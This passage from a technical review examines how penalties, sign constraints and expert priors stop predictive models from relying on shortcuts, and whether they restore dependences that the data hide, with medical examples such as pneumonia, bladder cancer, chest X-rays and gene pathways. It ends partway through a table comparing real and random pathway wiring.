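Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

and they build the shortcut in three ways. In the test data, S is always random.

| Shortcut in training | What it tracks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ | Known concepts only | Every penalty worked |
| S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ | Mostly unknown concepts | Only the causal effect penalty worked |
| S = Y + random noise | The label | Only the causal effect penalty worked |

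In the second case, the correct weights on U₁ and U₂ add up to 3. A weight of 1 on S can replace both, with the unpenalised weight on C₂ absorbing the rest. Rescaling S to variance 1 raises its weight to about 2.3, which is still below 3, so the L1 penalty is lower for the shortcut. L1 put all the weight on S, while L2 divided it between S and the unknown concepts.

A proposition in the paper gives conditions under which each penalty removes the shortcut completely. Suppose there is one feature of each kind, with Y = βc C + βu U and, in training, S = δc C + δu U, where all four numbers are positive. Adding a small weight s to S leaves the predictions unchanged if the weight on C falls by δc s and the weight on U by δu s. If an L1 penalty covers all three features, it changes by

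s(1 − δc − δu)

so it removes the shortcut only if δc + δu is at most 1. Otherwise S is a cheap package that replaces more weight than it costs. An L2 penalty never removes S completely in this setting, because a very small weight on S adds almost nothing to the sum of squares while the reductions on C and U lower it noticeably. A causal effect penalty works if the estimated effect of S is so close to zero that any weight on S is prohibitively expensive.

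For EYE, the condition also depends on βc and βu. Suppose Y = C + U, and S also equals C + U in training. The correct weights have an EYE penalty of 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. A weight of 1 on S alone has a penalty of 2, so EYE favours the shortcut.

Standardising every variable does not always make the conditions for L1 and EYE hold, although Hong and colleagues say it does because δc + δu then equals 1. If C and U are uncorrelated with variance 1, then S = (C + U)/√2 also has variance 1, but δc + δu is about 1.41. Standardising is sensible, since otherwise the units of measurement affect the penalty, but it does not prevent the model from relying on a shortcut.

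### Why the two papers disagree about EYE

Wang and colleagues state that the EYE method works even if S and U are correlated, while Hong and colleagues find that it fails when they are. The second assumption reconciles these claims by allowing S and U to be correlated only in a way that C accounts for. Suppose staff send patients with bone spurs to the mobile scanner, and bone spurs often occur with an unlisted sign of arthritis. The scanner is then correlated with the unlisted sign, but it adds no information about arthritis beyond what the bone spurs provide. But if the unlisted sign itself makes walking difficult, and so affects which scanner a patient goes to, the scanner carries information that the list lacks. The second and third synthetic shortcuts are of this kind.

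This condition is hard to rely on, because experts would have to judge how the shortcut relates to features they have not thought of. It also gives a practical reason to make the list as complete as possible, since each relevant feature that moves from U to C reduces what the shortcut can contribute.

The two papers still differ on what happens when the assumption fails. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the EYE method did at least as well as a standard model. Hong and colleagues report cases where it did far worse than no penalty. The next table gives the mean squared error when S is random at test time, for increasing training correlations between S and a single unknown concept.

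| Correlation of S with U in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

All these models fit the training data almost perfectly. The EYE results need some caution, because the penalty should have removed the shortcut in the first row, where S tracks almost nothing but the known concept. The error there is still 0.20, which suggests that part of the problem comes from how the experiment applied or optimised the penalty.

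### A guarantee for L2 that the experiments contradict

The L2 column is also surprising because, in the last row of the table, L2 has six times the error of no penalty. In another proposition, Hong and colleagues state that L1 and EYE may increase the weight on a shortcut, but that L2 and the causal penalties never leave it with more weight than training without a penalty. For L1, they argue that if U and S are identical, the penalty is no larger when all the weight is on S than when the two share it. For L2, they remove the part of U and S that C explains, then rewrite the remaining features as uncorrelated combinations. The penalty shrinks the weight on every combination, so they conclude that the weight on S shrinks too.

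The last step of the proof is the problem. Suppose that Y = C + U, that S = 2C + U in training, and that the penalty leaves C free. Once C is accounted for, U and S are the same, so the two combinations are their sum and their difference. The correct weights on U and S are (1, 0), which we can write as

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

The data determine only the first part. The second has no effect on the predictions, so even a weak penalty removes it and leaves weights of (0.5, 0.5). This lowers the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 0.5 but raises the weight on S from 0 to 0.5. When S becomes random, this model has a mean squared error of 1.5, close to the 1.48 in the table.

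Without a penalty, the data do not determine the weights, so there is no fixed value to compare with. But if S contained a trace of random noise, least squares would find (1, 0) given enough data, and a modest L2 penalty would still move the weights close to (0.5, 0.5). Under a plain L2 penalty, the proposition therefore holds for the overall size of the weights on U and S but not for the shortcut's weight, which is what matters.

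The same example explains why L1 fails suddenly. With C free, moving weight from U to S raises an L1 penalty as long as one unit of S replaces less than one unit of U. At S = 2C + U the exchange is one for one, so it leaves the penalty unchanged, and the result should match training without a penalty, as it does in the last row.

### Penalties weighted by estimated effects

The causal effect penalty was the only one that worked throughout, but Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand. They used 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so the penalty on a given weight was a thousand times larger for the shortcut. They did this to study the penalty separately from the estimation of the effects. The result shows that the penalty works if someone already knows which feature is the shortcut.

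Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, propose to estimate the effects from data. Their method needs training examples labelled with attributes that might matter, such as the colour and rotation of a digit. The first stage estimates how much changing each attribute would change the label. The second trains the classifier f with the penalty

Σ E[(f(x) − f(x′) − τᵢ)²]

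where x′ is the input with attribute i changed and τᵢ is its estimated effect. This is an attribution target, with the effect of a deliberate change as the attribution. For images, the changed input can be a rotated copy. For tweets, Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text to change what it suggested about the author's race.

The effects are hardest to estimate when the method is most needed. The table shows estimates for attributes whose true effect is zero, as the shortcut goes from agreeing with the feature it tracks in 50% of training examples (no link) to 99%. Each cell gives estimates from two estimators.

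| Dataset | 50% agreement | 80% agreement | 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, common cause observed | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.08 and 0.03 | 0.22 and 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, common cause hidden | −0.01 and 0.06 | 0.37 and 0.42 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Digits with rotation as shortcut | 0.02 and −0.01 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.27 and 0.31 |

With an estimated effect of 0.70, the penalty weight in the linear version is 1.4 instead of 1,000. Kumar and colleagues prove that the penalty can still work. In a linear model with separate features for each attribute, the penalised loss is lower for the classifier that ignores the shortcut as long as the estimated effects of the real attributes exceed those of the shortcuts by a certain factor and the penalty is strong enough. Their experiments are consistent with this. On the tweets and the two datasets above with large errors, changing the shortcut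 in the input altered the predictions less than under any competing method. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy across groups improved on the synthetic text and was about the same on the digits and tweets.

The approach isn't guaranteed to work when the label causes the input, which is arguably the case for diagnosis, since a disease produces the signs on an X-ray. It also can't separate two attributes that always occur together in the data. An expert's estimate of the effect could supply the missing information, and according to the theorem, the estimate would only have to get the order roughly right.

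### Digits, sentences and intensive care

Hong and colleagues also ran their comparison on three real datasets, to which they added or strengthened shortcuts. In Colored-MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in training, and this pairing was reversed in the test. The known concepts came from the last layer of a network trained on the same task with random colours, the unknown ones from a general image network, and the shortcuts from a network trained to recognise colour. With a suitable strength, every penalty restored good performance, and raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. However, the known concepts alone were enough to solve the task, so a penalty could suppress everything else without harming performance.

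The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "not" often accompany contradictions. The researchers made this correlation perfect in training and reversed it in the test. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse. The shortcut overlapped with the unknown concepts, and the penalties suppressed both. In the weight plots, EYE also narrowed the range of the known concepts' weights.

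The third task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care from 19 variables. Hong and colleagues added ten artificial shortcuts made from the length of stay itself, and the penalties again had trouble removing them. The researchers called a variable "known" if its correlation with the length of stay exceeded 0.1, without consulting an expert or textbook. This gave 12 known and 7 unknown variables, but a shortcut would easily meet the same criterion. The result is therefore evidence about the mathematical form of the penalties, but provides little evidence about how well clinical knowledge would have worked.

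Whether a penalty works also depends on the type of model. The penalties failed when Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a small neural network, even for the synthetic shortcut that tracked only known concepts. This is probably because later layers can amplify a small first-layer weight, so shrinking that weight may not reduce the network's dependence on the feature. Concept credible models avoid this problem by putting the penalty on the last layer, where each weight acts directly on the prediction.

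### Concepts taken from medical texts

In the experiments so far, the known concepts came from labelled attributes, from other networks or from correlations. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, take them from medical writing. Their method, knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks (KnoBo), builds a concept bottleneck model in five steps:

1. A search with the name of each diagnosis retrieves ten passages from a collection of medical texts.
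2. A language model, GPT-4, turns the passages into yes-or-no questions about an image, such as "Is there lung collapse?". A question must differ from earlier ones, be answerable from the image, and have enough positive and negative examples in a collection of reports.
3. The new questions serve as the next search terms, until there are about 200. The 150 that a classifier can answer most accurately remain.
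4. For each question, a smaller language model reads 2,000 reports and decides whether each implies yes or no. These answers train a logistic regression that estimates the answer from the image.
5. A linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the 150 estimated answers.

The last step includes a penalty. For each pair of a diagnosis and a concept, a language model states whether the concept should count for the diagnosis (+1) or against it (−1). If W is the table of weights and W₀ the table of signs, the penalty is the average of

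|tanh(W) − W₀|

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A weight with the wrong sign incurs a large penalty, while one that is already large in the right direction can grow further with hardly any effect on the penalty. The prior therefore specifies only the direction of a weight, and the data determine its size.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with a severe shortcut, five of chest X-rays and five of skin lesions. In each training set, patients with one diagnosis came from one group and patients with the other diagnosis came from another. The test data reversed this pairing. The groups differed in sex, age, race or skin colour, position during the X-ray, body site, or hospital. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores close to 0%, and guessing scores 50%. The columns headed "ordinary" give accuracy on ten further datasets without a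 deliberate shortcut.

| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned image network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear layer on fixed image features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| KnoBo without the sign penalty | 91.6% | 48.1% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 69.1% | 78.4% |
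| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

Under reversal, the model outperforms the fine-tuned network by 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. Most of this gain comes from restricting the model to named concepts, while the sign penalty added 10.7 points on X-rays and 1.4 on skin lesions. On ordinary skin data, the restriction lowered performance by about six points. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to poorer training material, because the skin photographs had no doctors' reports and the captions came from GPT-4V, a model that can process images.

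The hospital datasets show the largest effect. When the two X-ray diagnoses came from different collections, reversing that pairing at test time cut the fine-tuned network's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%, and KnoBo's from 91.6% to 52.3%. For skin lesions from Barcelona and Vienna, the fine-tuned network fell from 99.2% to 10.0% and KnoBo from 88.2% to 77.5%.

However, KnoBo often still depended on the shortcut. On X-rays where the shortcut was reversed, it scored 38.8% when the shortcut was age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position, both worse than guessing. One plausible explanation is that the first assumption of Wang and colleagues fails. The classifier for a concept such as lung collapse learns from images, so it may itself respond to age or position and bring the shortcut in through the concept. Some concepts can even be the shortcut. Medical students checked 300 of the generated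 questions and marked "Are skin lesions involving the face and scalp?" as irrelevant to diagnosis. In the dataset where body site was the shortcut, the answer to that question would almost reveal the diagnosis.

The paper also reports results for a model that used the same list of concepts plus an unrestricted second channel for unknown features. It scored 30.6% on the reversed X-rays, no better than the linear layer on image features. This model also recognised the concepts by a cruder method, but KnoBo still reached 51.5% with cruder recognition, so the unrestricted channel probably caused most of the loss in accuracy. The residual method has a similar design but did well on the birds, where the shortcut was redundant given the concepts. When a shortcut almost determines the label, it carries much predictive information that the concepts lack, and the second channel can learn it.

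Yang and colleagues compared four text collections and GPT-4's own suggestions without documents. PubMed, a biomedical research database from which they used 5.5 million articles, did best, averaging 73.7% on X-rays across the shortcut and ordinary datasets. Textbooks, Wikipedia and the clinical reference StatPearls scored 72.4% to 72.8%, and using no documents scored 72.9%. On skin lesions, all five options scored between 77.7% and 78.2%. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, and without one, these differences are too small to establish a ranking. But documents let a doctor trace each question back to the passage it came from.

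The method needs images with written reports, which may not exist for rare conditions, but it does not need many. Using 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000 lowered the overall X-ray score only from 73.7% to 72.1%.

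## Can a prior restore a dependence that the data hide or reverse?

Penalising a shortcut restores a real relation only if the training data show that relation. In the three-feature example, weight taken from S moves to C because C predicts the label with the right sign. In the pneumonia data, however, asthmatic patients died less often, so a penalty on every irrelevant feature would have left the coefficient for asthma negative. To supply a missing dependence, an expert has to specify something about the relation itself. How much they have to specify depends on why the data fail to show the relation.

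### Three causes

**Little variation.** A trial that enrols only people aged 60 to 65 shows little about the effect of age, even if it enrols thousands.

Sample selection can reverse a relation in the data, as treatment does with asthma. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the training data contain only fit, very active runners, who eat a lot. A network could learn that a high calorie intake goes with a low body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. It would then be wrong about people who eat as much but do not run.

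When a study has too few cases, noise can hide a real effect. This is common when a study measures thousands of genes in a few hundred patients.

An example with one feature shows how these cases differ. Suppose the feature's true coefficient is 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and an expert correctly sets a target of 0.5 with λ = 100. The penalised coefficient is then the weighted average, described earlier, of the least-squares estimate and the target.

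| Cause | Sum of squared feature values | Least squares | Sign constraint (at least 0) | Target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little variation | 1 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Reversed sign | 10,000 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Too few cases | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A list of known features helps least, because exempting a feature from the penalty only returns its least-squares estimate. When there are few cases and many features, a list can still help by reducing noise from the other features. A sign constraint removes a wrong sign but leaves the coefficient at zero. A target value for the coefficient works well when the data contain little information, but it barely moves a reversed coefficient. Here λ would have to exceed 10,000 to make the coefficient positive, and every additional patient raises that threshold.

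More data therefore do not correct a reversed sign. *Orca* (2026) simulates patients who respond weakly to insulin and so receive more of it, while their glucose stays high. A model that ignored differences between patients estimated the effect of insulin incorrectly at every density of measurements. In *FlatASCEND* (2026), a model trained on real records to generate patient histories also learned that insulin goes with higher glucose, because doctors prescribe it to people whose glucose is high.

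### How the pneumonia model was repaired

Researchers discovered the asthma problem in the mid-1990s, in a project to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a system that learned readable rules from the data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the project team assumed that the networks had learned it too.

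Caruana and colleagues list the repairs the team could have made to the networks: dropping the asthma feature, retraining without asthmatic patients, or relabelling those patients as deaths. Relabelling would wrongly treat intensive care as death. Dropping the feature may leave part of the reversed relation in place, carried by related features such as wheezing. The team chose logistic regression instead, because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could see the asthma coefficient and change it.

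Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and advised checking this before editing the curves.

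An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting it to zero stops the model from counting asthma in favour of sending a patient home, but it also leaves out a real danger. Redrawing the term restores the dependence, but its size comes entirely from the expert because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. In effect, the edit is a prior applied after training and too strong for the data to change. It leaves the other curves as the model fitted them alongside the reversed term.

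### What a sign constraint does to a contradicted feature

A sign constraint makes this kind of repair during training. In a linear model, it requires the weights of risk factors to be at least zero and those of protective factors to be at most zero. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) describes such restrictions as nearly universal in clinical scores. Lenders use them too. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), the predicted risk of default cannot fall as payment delays increase. The equivalent for models built from decision trees is a monotonic constraint, which makes training reject any split that would move the prediction the wrong way.

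In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) applied seven such constraints to XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. In the raw data, the cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with tumours confined to the bladder's inner lining, but in 28.4% of those whose tumours had grown deeper. The likely explanation is that worse cases were treated more intensively, but the trial had no measure of treatment intensity independent enough of severity to test this.

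The researchers tested the unconstrained model by changing one feature of one patient at a time to the next-worse value and checking whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of these tests for tumour stage and in 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat form of the cancer. The constraints reduced both figures to zero by design, and the AUC hardly changed (0.723 compared with 0.718).

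However, the constrained model did not learn that a worse stage means a higher risk. Stage fell to 17th of 18 features in importance, and carcinoma in situ fell to last. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" these features rather than correcting the direction of their effects, and they consider a model without a stage effect safer than one with an inverted effect. The zero in the table above represents this missing stage effect.

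The result was different for the number of tumours. More tumours were associated with more recurrences in the raw data, yet the unconstrained model reversed this relation in 19.7% of tests. Noise is a plausible reason, since by one standard a model with 18 predictors needs 1,454 patients. Under the constraints, the number of tumours stayed among the five most important features. In this one dataset, then, the constraints corrected the model's use of a relation that the data supported, but removed the relations that the data contradicted.

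### Prostate cancer and the clinicians' verdict

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, from 85,432 US patients treated for prostate cancer, of whom 74.9% were alive ten years later. Even so, the survival predicted by XGBoost rose and fell erratically as tumour stage increased, whereas clinicians expect it only to fall. Predicted survival also varied erratically with prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, and with one of the grades that pathologists give to the tumour's cells. These irregularities appeared both where there were few patients and where there were many.

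Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the others stayed fixed. They used the majority answers and a further discussion with one clinician to choose nine features that should only lower survival as they increase, including age, other illnesses and several measures of stage. These constraints made the curves consistent with the clinicians' view and left the AUC unchanged at 0.77. To find out when the constraints improve prediction, the researchers trained both the constrained and unconstrained models on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two were equally accurate with larger samples.

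Forcing the nine features in the opposite direction lowered performance at every sample size. This suggests that the data broadly matched the clinicians' expectations, and that the constraints mostly removed noise. Reversing a constraint is also a useful diagnostic, because if the opposite constraint on a feature fits better than the expected one, the source data probably reverse that relation. In that case, a sign constraint will only suppress the reversed relation, not restore the expected one.

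It is less clear whether clinicians prefer the constrained model. Six clinicians judged 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, the clinician saw two explanations of the predicted survival, one from each model, and chose the better. Each explanation showed the five features with the largest SHAP values, which are attributions that add up to the prediction. The clinicians had no overall preference for the constrained model, choosing it 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2 to 54.2). They chose it more often when the two models' attributions differed more, with the odds rising by about 34% per unit of difference (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues conclude that clinicians can detect the better-aligned model when the difference is large. The evidence for this is weak because only one clinician judged each patient, and five features may not show where a constraint acted.

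### Matching the slope of a learned effect

Kancheti and colleagues' method, CREDO, asks for more than a sign. The expert supplies a curve gᵢ for the effect of feature i, and training penalises the network f when its slope differs from the slope of that curve:

(1/N) Σ max(0, Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ − gᵢ′(xᵢ)| − ε)

The outer sum runs over the N training examples and the inner sum over the features for which the expert gave a curve. Differences within the tolerance ε add no penalty.

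Suppose an expert believes that 100 extra calories a day raise BMI by 0.2, and the network, trained on runners, has a slope of −0.1. With ε = 0.05, the penalty for that example is 0.25. At a slope of zero the penalty would still be 0.15, so it continues to favour a higher slope even after the slope stops being negative, which a sign constraint does not do.

The expert also has to say which effect the curve describes. Owning a dog may lower BMI, but only because dog owners walk more. If each dog adds 3 miles a week and each mile lowers BMI by 0.1, the *total effect* of a dog is −0.3, while its *direct effect*, with miles held fixed, is 0. For a direct effect, the penalty uses the ordinary slope. (The paper distinguishes two kinds of direct effect, depending on whether the intermediate features stay at set values or at those they would have under a baseline treatment.) For a total effect, it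 uses

∂f/∂t + Σⱼ (∂f/∂zⱼ × dzⱼ/dt)

where t is the feature of interest and the zⱼ are the features through which it acts. Someone has to know which features those are, and Kancheti and colleagues estimate their response to t with separate regressions on the training data. Without that knowledge, the method can only constrain direct effects.

They call the result the network's "learned causal effect", meaning the effect of changing an input on the network's prediction. This effect can always be calculated, but it doesn't establish whether calories raise anyone's BMI. On that question, the method assumes the expert is right.

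The experiments covered twelve datasets, some simulated and some real. In four cases, an ordinary network learned a relation that contradicted the prior. The table shows the correlation between the network's learned curve and the prior's curve, where 1 means the same shape and −1 means a mirror image.

| Data and required effect | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, CREDO | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CREDO |
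|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: a larger engine lowers mileage | −0.945 | 0.977 | 88% | 87% |
| Simulated patients: lung cancer causes breathlessness | −0.989 | 0.964 | 85% | 85% |
| Simulated environment: ozone goes with more rain | −0.494 | 1.000 | 81% | 82% |
| Titanic: children are likelier to survive | −0.40 | 0.99 | 81% | 81% |

CREDO reversed all four curves with almost no change in accuracy. On Boston house prices, however, where the ordinary network already had the right signs, CREDO reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 85.3%.

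Kancheti and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the test inputs. With the strongest noise, accuracy on the cars was 79.7% with CREDO and 68.4% without it, but with the weakest noise the network without CREDO was slightly better. On two synthetic functions tested outside the training range, CREDO reduced the squared error from 0.094 to 0.073 and from 21.75 to 20.29. None of these tests resembles the BMI example, in which a relation hidden in the training population reappears in another population.

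The method's way of choosing a slope could fail in that example. When the expert gives only a shape, such as a rising line, the researchers try 10 to 20 slopes and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data. This worked in a synthetic test with a true slope of 2, where an assumed slope of 2 gave the highest accuracy (87.6%, against 87.0% with no prior). But on validation data drawn from the same runners, the flattest slope tried would score best.

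### When two causes always occur together

A feature can vary a great deal but almost never independently of other features. For example, people with type 1 diabetes take insulin, which lowers glucose, at about the same time as they eat carbohydrates, which raise it. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) found in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* that a model trained on such data can learn that eating lowers glucose.

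In their synthetic version, each unit of carbohydrates x₁ raises the outcome's rate of change by one, each unit of insulin x₂ lowers it by one, and x₂ is always about 1.5x₁. The data therefore determine only the combined effect, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per unit of x₁. The correct weights, 1 and −1, produce this effect, but so do −2 and 1, which both have the wrong sign. In a linear model, a weak ridge penalty would give weights of about −0.15 and −0.23, so carbohydrates would appear to lower glucose. Adding sign constraints would give 0 and −0.33, which removes the effect of carbohydrates from the model.

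Zou and colleagues use knowledge about rankings instead. During training, the model receives three versions of the same situation, for example with 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate added, and predicts glucose for each. The loss is

(1 − α) × prediction loss + α × ranking loss

where the ranking loss is large if the model gives a low probability to the version that should have the highest average glucose. A zero effect does not satisfy it, because the three versions would tie. But the loss keeps falling as the gaps between versions widen, so the ranking does not determine how large the effect should be.

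They tested this on 143 exercise sessions from 78 people, predicting glucose for the half hour after exercise. Without the ranking loss, most models were no better than chance at identifying the right version. With it, errors fell sharply, and prediction error stayed stable over a wide range of α for models with known physiology built in. Training on carbohydrates and insulin separately also improved the ranking of insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios, which the loss had not covered.

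### Known genes and too few patients

For many genes, a field has no agreed curve or ranking, only a record that the gene is associated with a disease. Baek, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation*, use such lists through the distances between patients. They first measure how far apart each pair of patients is on the known genes alone. They then measure how far apart the same two patients are in one of the network's inner layers, and divide each set of distances by its largest value. The penalty is

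Σ (distance on known genes − distance inside the network)²

summed over all pairs. Patients with similar known genes should thus look similar to the network, while the other genes remain available to it. The penalty contains nothing about the direction of an effect, so it cannot correct a reversed sign.

A prior can help when cases are few. In a simulation with 1,000 samples and 100 features, five features mattered, and the list included three of them. At the best penalty strength, the mean squared error fell from 1.05 to 0.56, and the average importance of the listed features rose from 1.7 to 5.9. The importance of an unlisted feature that worked together with a listed one rose from 2.4 to 5.6, but that of an unlisted feature with an independent effect barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.8.

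The researchers then predicted survival in ten cancer datasets, using lists of 87 to 478 genes and three kinds of network. They measured accuracy by the C-index, the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients survives longer. For the Cox-nnet network, the prior raised the average C-index from 0.656 to 0.668, while using only the listed genes lowered it to 0.642. The next table compares the real lists with random genes for four of the cancers.

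| Cancer | No list | Random genes | Known genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.653 |
| Colon | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.635 |
| Lung (squamous) | 0.483 | 0.511 | 0.514 |
| Kidney (papillary) | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.802 |

Both prediction and the explanation improved. Baek and colleagues attribute the gains to the biological content of the lists, which fits the liver results. But in the two cancers with the largest gains, random genes produced much of the improvement, about two-thirds in colon cancer and nine-tenths in squamous lung cancer. Much of the benefit in those cancers therefore seems to come from the form of the penalty.

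The networks also recovered known markers. In liver cancer, the three networks' 100 most important genes included 45, 61 and 62 from the list, compared with 24, 16 and 22 without the penalty. This is weak evidence about biology, because the penalty rewards a network for organising patients by those genes. Baek and colleagues also searched the literature and found support for 7 to 12 unlisted genes near the top of each ranking. It is hard to know how surprising that is without the same search for the unpenalised networks' top genes.

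### Agreement with a prior is not confirmation

A model trained to show a known relation provides no new evidence for it. The correlation of 0.977 for engine size, the absence of violations in the bladder model and the 62 liver genes all measure how well training enforced the prior. They would look much the same if the prior were false and the penalty strong enough. Unchanged accuracy at the source does not show that the prior is true either, since the data may be compatible with both a true and a false prior.

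Testing whether a restored dependence is real or only imposed by the prior requires data in which whatever hid the relation is absent. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it. At the original hospitals, where asthmatics received intensive care, a model that predicts 5% appears accurate and a repaired model that predicts 20% appears badly wrong. At a hospital that treats asthmatics like everyone else, the repaired model should be more accurate. If asthma were harmless, the repaired model would be less accurate there too. The comparison should evaluate asthmatic patients separately, because they may be too few to affect the overall AUC, and should include the same model with no prior and with a placebo prior. Fitting a model without any prior to the new data would also show whether the expected sign appears unaided.

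If a feature hardly varied in the original data, the new sample has to include cases from the missing range, such as people who eat a lot and do not run. A larger sample from the source population is enough if the only problem was too few cases.

The studies above mostly don't do this. Abbas and colleagues tested their models on hospitals left out of training, and the AUC was 0.721 with and without constraints. But these hospitals belonged to the same trial, so they may have treated advanced tumours in the same way. Zou and colleagues scored the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios against the expected ranking rather than against measured glucose. Randomising care would give the cleanest answer, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical. A hospital with a different admission policy, or records from before and after a policy changed, may be the best available substitute.

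## Does the content of the knowledge matter, and what does wrong knowledge cost?

Any penalty restricts a model, and restriction alone can improve its predictions. In the example with two correlated inputs, ordinary ridge regression used no expert knowledge but still produced more than half the improvement at the second hospital that the expert's target for S produced.

### The placebo test

The fairer comparison is with a placebo prior, made by shuffling the list of known features, swapping the targets or reconnecting a gene network at random. Researchers then retrain the model with the same kind of penalty at the same strength. If performance stays the same, the benefit came from the form of the penalty rather than the knowledge in it. The hospital-infection study used a permuted list for this test, and Erion and colleagues used random gene networks.

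With only two inputs, the placebo moves the zero target from S to C, which is the wrong advice considered earlier. At λ = 1, its error at the second hospital is 1.52, worse than with no penalty, but it fits the source hospital better than the correct advice does. The placebo would therefore score better than the correct advice in a test on source data. Testing whether knowledge protects against a shortcut requires data in which the shortcut's link to the label has changed.

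The scrambling also needs care, because it can remove more than the knowledge being tested. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* draws new links at random and keeps their total number, but not the number at each node. Some genes in a real network have far more links than others, so if the real network performs better, these hubs could be the reason, regardless of which genes they connect to. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) lists stricter controls. One rewires a network while keeping each node's number of links. Another permutes the labels of gene pairs only among pairs with similar numbers of links and similarly correlated activity.

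Scrambling can also remove too little, and a placebo that keeps part of the truth makes the real knowledge look less useful than it is. Suppose an expert gives the signs of ten effects and eight are positive. Shuffling the signs among the features still leaves each one correct 68% of the time on average (0.8² + 0.2²), because most of the signs are still positive. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* had this problem with a network of cell signals. Its shuffled controls mostly predicted worse than the real network but still identified known regulators, and the controls most similar to the real network identified them best.

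### Biological pathways against random wiring

Biologists group genes into pathways, sets of genes that work together in a process such as cell division, and publish them in databases such as Reactome and KEGG. In many neural networks for medical prediction, each neuron in one layer represents a pathway from these databases and receives input only from the genes in that pathway. This is an extreme prior, since every missing connection amounts to a weight with a target of zero and no uncertainty. Typically, 97% to 99% of the possible connections are missing.

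Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues tested 15 published models of this type in *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025). They replaced the biological connections with random ones but kept the number of connections per neuron. For models that arrange genes as a graph or an image, they kept the number of links or the number of genes per pathway. They ran both versions on 20 random splits of each model's own data, with 80% for training. They used either the published settings or settings tuned for the biological version, so any advantage from tuning went to that version. The table shows eight of the models.

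| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathCNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| P-NET | State of a cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| AutoSurv | Survival time | C-index | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
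| pathDNN | Response to drugs | Variance explained | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Survival time | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

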